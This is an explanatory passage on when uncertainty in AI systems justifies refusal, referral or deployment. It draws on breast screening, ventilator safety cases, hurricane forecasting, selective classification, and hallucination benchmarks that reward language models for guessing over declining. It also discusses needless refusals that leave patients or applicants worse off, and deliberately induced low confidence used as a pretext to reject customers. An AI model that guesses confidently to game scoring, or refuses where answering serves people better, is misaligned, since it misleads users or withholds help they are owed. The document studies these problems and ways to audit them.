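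There may also be too few people. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI reduced total reading time by 32% but increased the number of readings needed to settle disagreements by 60%. Some clinics reserve those readings for certain staff, so they could run short of those people even as the total workload falls.

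Referred cases can also serve as training data, since a person has already labelled them. But a network trained only on these would get no corrections for its confident mistakes, which never reach a person. Engineers can also send people a random sample of the confident cases, although when mistakes are rare, people must check many cases to find one. If radiologists in the German trial had read only a random 5% of the examinations labelled "normal", they would have read about 7,700 and could have expected to find one of the 20 cancers.

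## When does uncertainty justify refusal?

Referring a doubtful case to a person assumes that the system is already in use and that someone can take over the case. Uncertainty can also lead to outright refusal. A hospital can refuse to install a system, an installed system can give no answer for a particular patient, and a bank can refuse someone a loan because its model's prediction about them is uncertain. These refusals need separate justifications because they harm different people. When a hospital decides against a system, every patient the system would have helped loses out, whereas a refused loan mainly harms the applicant.

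### The case against deployment

*Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) discusses a system that predicts when an intensive care patient can come off a ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too early or too late can harm the patient.

The case for refusing such a system starts with the difficulty of specifying what it must do. Engineers normally write down what software must do for every input, then check that it does so. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that anyone who could write such a specification for an AI system could probably program the task without AI. The training data serve as the specification instead, and they may not match what the designers want. Testing cannot solve this problem, because a network that is right about two similar patients can still be wrong about a third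 who falls between them. Engineers correct an error by changing the data or the training. Either change can alter the output for any other patient, so they have to repeat all the tests. Adelard concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software.

Because of ontological uncertainty, even a perfect test result puts no limit on failures in conditions nobody thought of. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes the consequence as a gap between the estimated failure rate and the real one. The size of the gap depends on how often the system meets conditions that expose a hidden weakness, and that frequency is unknown before release.

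Finally, the harm may be impossible to undo. A hospital that waits can still install the system next year, but a death caused by installing it too early is permanent. The harm may also reach more patients than one doctor's bad habit would, because every hospital with the same network has the same fault. If 200 hospitals each use it for ten patients a week and the fault takes eight weeks to notice, up to 16,000 patients may have been at risk. If nobody can put an upper limit on how likely or how severe a failure is, waiting looks like the only safe choice.

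### The case for managing the uncertainty

Waiting isn't safe if current practice also harms people. Suppose doctors now remove the tube too early in 8% of patients, and a trial shows that with the system they would do so in 5%, with an upper bound of 7%. Refusing the system then probably means at least one more early removal per hundred patients.

UK nuclear regulation allows similar reasoning. Operators must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard accepts that an AI component can meet this requirement even if it is less reliable than ordinary software, provided that it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. A robot that cleans a contaminated building might qualify because it replaces a person who would otherwise be exposed to radiation.

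The claim that an AI system is no worse than current practice is weak without good data on that practice, which often don't exist. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that developers often compare AI with people or programs that nobody has formally certified.

Kaas and Habli reject certainty as a standard for any system. A claim that a machine is safe rests on an informal argument, which can turn out to be wrong even when good evidence supports it. Someone who refused every machine whose safety was uncertain would therefore have to refuse lifts too. They also separate facts from values. Whether a lift's cables can hold a hundred times the load is a question of fact, but deciding whether that is enough takes a value judgement. Likewise, two doctors may accept the 7% bound and still disagree about the ventilator system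 because one thinks the limit should be 3%.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show that a particular network is safe enough. Engineers can't calculate the errors of a large network the way they can calculate the strength of a cable.

An operator can also narrow the use of a system instead of refusing it. Adelard mostly considers networks that stop learning before deployment, because a network that kept learning would need evidence for every version it might become. Engineers can bias a classifier towards the safer error, so that a face recognition system at the gate of a nuclear site denies entry when a match is uncertain. A hospital can first run a system in the background, as the London breast-screening sites did, then let it advise doctors, and only later let it make decisions. The early stages limit the harm while the hospital collects evidence for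 the later ones.

Staging works only if people notice failures early enough to limit the damage, and Adelard doubts that adding a human supervisor is enough. A safety driver in a self-driving car has to recognise that the car is driving badly in time to stop it, and a supervisor who can't do this may be there mainly to take the blame.

Refusal is therefore easiest to justify when a failure could be severe and irreversible, nobody could interrupt it, and current practice is tolerable. In the ventilator example, current practice is worse than the system and a doctor can check each recommendation, so a supervised trial is easier to defend than a ban.

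### What a safety case records

Operators who decide to go ahead can set out their reasons in a safety case. Lee and colleagues describe its three parts as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For the ventilator system, the main claim might be that trained staff in one unit will remove the tube too early in no more than 7% of patients. A defeater is anything that would undermine the claim. Kaas and Habli's examples are moving the system to a different hospital and letting untrained staff use it.

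*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a way to record the remaining doubts, which is to write a separate confidence argument alongside the safety argument. It covers the assumptions that the stated context is right, that the evidence is sound and that the conclusion follows from it. For each assumption, engineers write down why they believe it, what doubt remains (an "assurance deficit") and why the doubt is small enough to accept. Part of the record for the ventilator system might look like this:

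| Assumption | Remaining doubt | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the unit's patients resemble those in the trial | The trial included few patients over 80 | Many of the unit's patients are over 80, and nobody has tested the system on such patients |
| Evidence: the upper bound on early removals is 7% | One team judged which removals were too early | A second team's judgements put the bound above 7% |
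| Inference: good results in the trial mean safe use afterwards | Busy staff may stop checking the advice | Staff in a realistic exercise follow advice that is plainly wrong |

The hospital should set its limit before it sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to accept 9%. Missing evidence should also count against a release. If nobody has tested the system on patients over 80, the hospital can exclude them or wait for a test.

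Some researchers combine all the doubts into a single confidence figure, but this requires a number for each part of the argument, and those numbers are partly guesswork. One unanswered doubt about a severe harm is a good reason to stop a release, however high the figure. People also write safety cases to persuade someone, usually a regulator or a customer, so an independent reviewer should look for defeaters that the writers left out.

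A safety case can go out of date even if the operator changes nothing. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products rely on a language model owned by another company, which can change the model at any time. If it does, the evidence in the safety case describes a model that is no longer in use, so the case should be reopened after each update.

### Hurricane forecasts and cars

Hurricane forecasters already use AI models they don't fully understand, in decisions that affect many lives. The US National Hurricane Center began using such models in June 2025, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP report. On average, three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes meteorologists who say they do not know why the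 model gets a forecast right or wrong.

In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, but it predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the Center's blended forecast.

A single model's forecast can change drastically from one run to the next, so the Center's specialists compare several AI and conventional models, decide which ones suit the storm, and blend them. They also study live data from aircraft and satellites and issue an update every six hours. DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm, which lets forecasters see how widely the possible paths spread.

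It is harder for a car to use an uncertain network the way hurricane forecasters do. No specialist can review a car's perception before the car has to brake. This is a bigger obstacle than the stakes, since a bad hurricane forecast could kill far more people than a car crash. The forecasters' model also only gives advice, so they can discard it and still issue a forecast from their other models. A car that depends on one network may have no alternative except to stop, which can itself be dangerous on a motorway.

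Forecasters can also check the AI's output against physics-based models of the atmosphere. A car can check its camera against radar and a map, but no equation predicts whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Finally, forecasters learn within days where a hurricane went, whereas a car's failure to detect a pedestrian who happens to step back may leave no record. The hurricane case is therefore better evidence for tools that advise people who have time to think, including the ventilator system, than for machines that act on their own.

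### The cost of silence

A system that refuses to answer can still affect what happens. Suppose the ventilator system estimates an 80% chance that a patient is ready to have the tube removed. Removing it too early has a loss of 10, and leaving it in for an unnecessary day has a loss of 3. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for removing the tube and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for leaving it in. If no doctor is free until tomorrow, refusing to answer leaves the tube in, which is the worse option. Refusing does little harm if a doctor can come within the hour.

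A system may also refuse to answer more often for some groups of people, and give them worse answers when it does respond. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested selective prediction on five datasets in which networks tend to rely on misleading clues. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss the condition in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

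Abstention does not solve this problem if the network is confident about its mistakes. Suppose it reads 1,000 X-rays, then refers the ones with low confidence to a doctor:

| | Fluid but no tube | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Correct if the network answers every case | 40 (40%) | 810 (90%) |
| Cases it answers when it can abstain | 40 | 750 |
| Correct among those answers | 10 (25%) | 720 (96%) |

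Accuracy on the cases the network still answers rises from 85% to 92% overall, but falls from 40% to 25% for patients with fluid and no tube. These patients could still benefit, because the network now gives 30 out of 100 of them a wrong answer instead of 60, and a doctor may read the referred cases correctly. But the network refers 60% of them, compared with 17% of everyone else, so they suffer most if referral means a long wait. A doctor who assumes that the 92% applies to every patient will also trust the network's answers for this group too much.

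In the experiments, abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it did not always help the worst group. On photographs sorted by hair colour, that group's accuracy fell as the network answered fewer cases. On pairs of sentences, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. The other three datasets gave mixed results for the worst group.

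Jones and colleagues also worked out when abstention helps. They scored each answer by the network's confidence, with a positive sign if the answer was correct and a negative sign if it was wrong. If a group's scores follow a bell curve, abstention raises accuracy for that group when the network gets more than half of its cases right and lowers it when the network gets more than half wrong. To prevent this harm, they trained networks to be about equally accurate for all groups before abstaining, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, which developers often don't know.

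### Language models that decline to answer

Common tests give developers little reason to encourage chatbots to say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer and the tenth gave partial credit at most. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Developers who choose models by such scores therefore favour models that guess.

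Guessing is a particular problem with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training can teach it to decline such questions if the scoring favors declining over guessing.

OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column of the table adds a score that subtracts one point for each error.

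| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as the more cautious model. With the penalty for wrong answers, the cautious model scores far higher, although it would have scored even higher by declining every question.

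Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in the question itself. If the model should answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, an error should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This exceeds zero, the score for declining, exactly when $p > t$. A 75% threshold needs a penalty of 3, and a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9.

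Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often when the threshold was higher, but they still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

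The study also tested a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated how answers would be scored, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of zero, where declining makes no sense, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. This is good evidence that the usual scoring discourages a useful method, but it is not yet known whether developers would train more careful models if benchmarks changed. A fixed penalty is also only a rough stand-in for real harm, because inventing a lift's load limit is usually more harmful than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

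*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) proposes an "informed refusal", which tells the user more than a bare "I don't know", for systems in which several language models debate a question. If the models reason well but still disagree, the system reports which answers remain in dispute, what evidence is missing, and which question would settle the matter. For a patient with chest pain, it might report that the models disagree on whether the cause is a heart attack or a muscle strain, and that a blood test would settle it. The system measures disagreement with the same formula as the epistemic part of the entropy split. The paper's experiments concern how models respond to criticism, so the usefulness of these refusals is still untested.

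Sometimes more information would not settle a question, because the situation allows several legitimate interpretations. *Beyond Quantification* (Flynn, 2025) summarises a paper by Delacroix and colleagues about such situations. For example, a medical system may identify a patient's injuries with high confidence but miss signs of domestic abuse. Delacroix and colleagues suggest that the system should prompt the doctor to ask open-ended questions about the patient's circumstances, which is more useful than giving a percentage or no answer. They want doctors, teachers and other professionals to decide together how systems express such doubts. Testing whether this works would be hard, because there is often no agreed right answer to compare with.

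### Uncertainty as a pretext

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) show in *Confidential Guardian* that an institution can deliberately make its model uncertain. A dishonest bank could make its model report low confidence for people it does not want as customers, then turn them away on the grounds that the model is unsure. The model's predictions can remain accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not expose the bank.

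A calibration audit can show that a model's confidence is too low for a particular group. An independent auditor runs the model on reference cases with known outcomes and compares its confidence with its accuracy. Suppose the model reports 60% confidence for applicants from one district but is right about 95% of them. Even with only 100 applicants from that district, the 35-point gap is far too large to be chance. But good overall calibration can hide the gap, as it did for the sign recogniser at night, so the auditor has to check groups separately and needs enough people from the targeted group in the reference set.

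The bank might also show the auditor one model and use another, or invent the confidence figures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore combine the audit with a cryptographic proof that each reported confidence comes from the deployed model. The bank can provide the proof without revealing how the model works.

An audit cannot establish intent, because some networks are underconfident by accident. The applicants lose out either way, so the bank should correct the model.

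A model that passes the audit can still give the bank a poor reason to refuse someone. Suppose it puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, and 60% of similar applicants do repay. If the figure comes from detailed records of many people in the same financial position, refusing the loan is an ordinary judgement about risk. If the model outputs 60% because the applicant has just moved to the country and the bank has no record of their finances, the uncertainty is largely epistemic, and the bank could reduce it by asking for payslips or a foreign credit report. A refusal that names the missing document at least gives the applicant a way to change the decision.
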